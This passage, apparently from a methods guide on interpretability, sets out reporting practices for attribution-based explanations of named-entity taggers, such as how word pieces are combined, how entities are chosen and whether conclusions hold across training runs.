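For an entity tagger, the evaluator should explain in the entry on features how they combined word pieces and whether the name and context totals are sums or averages. In the entry on failures, they should mention redundancy and report the interaction between name and context as a measure of it.

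The checklist has no separate item for the question the user wants answered, although its first three items come under the heading of specifying the question. Evaluators should write that question down, because it determines whether the other choices make sense. For example, to learn whether the tagger would still find a person if the verb changed, evaluators need to substitute other verbs, and no choice of baseline for integrated gradients would make up for skipping this.

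Evaluators of NER explanations should also report how they chose the entities, including whether the spans came from the tagger or the gold labels and how they treated entities the tagger missed. They should also state whether their conclusion is about one trained tagger or a way of training taggers. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues point out that models with the same accuracy can differ in their internal mechanisms and produce contradictory attributions for the same input. A claim that "BERT taggers rely on names" therefore needs results from several training runs, while a claim about a particular hospital's tagger needs results from that tagger.
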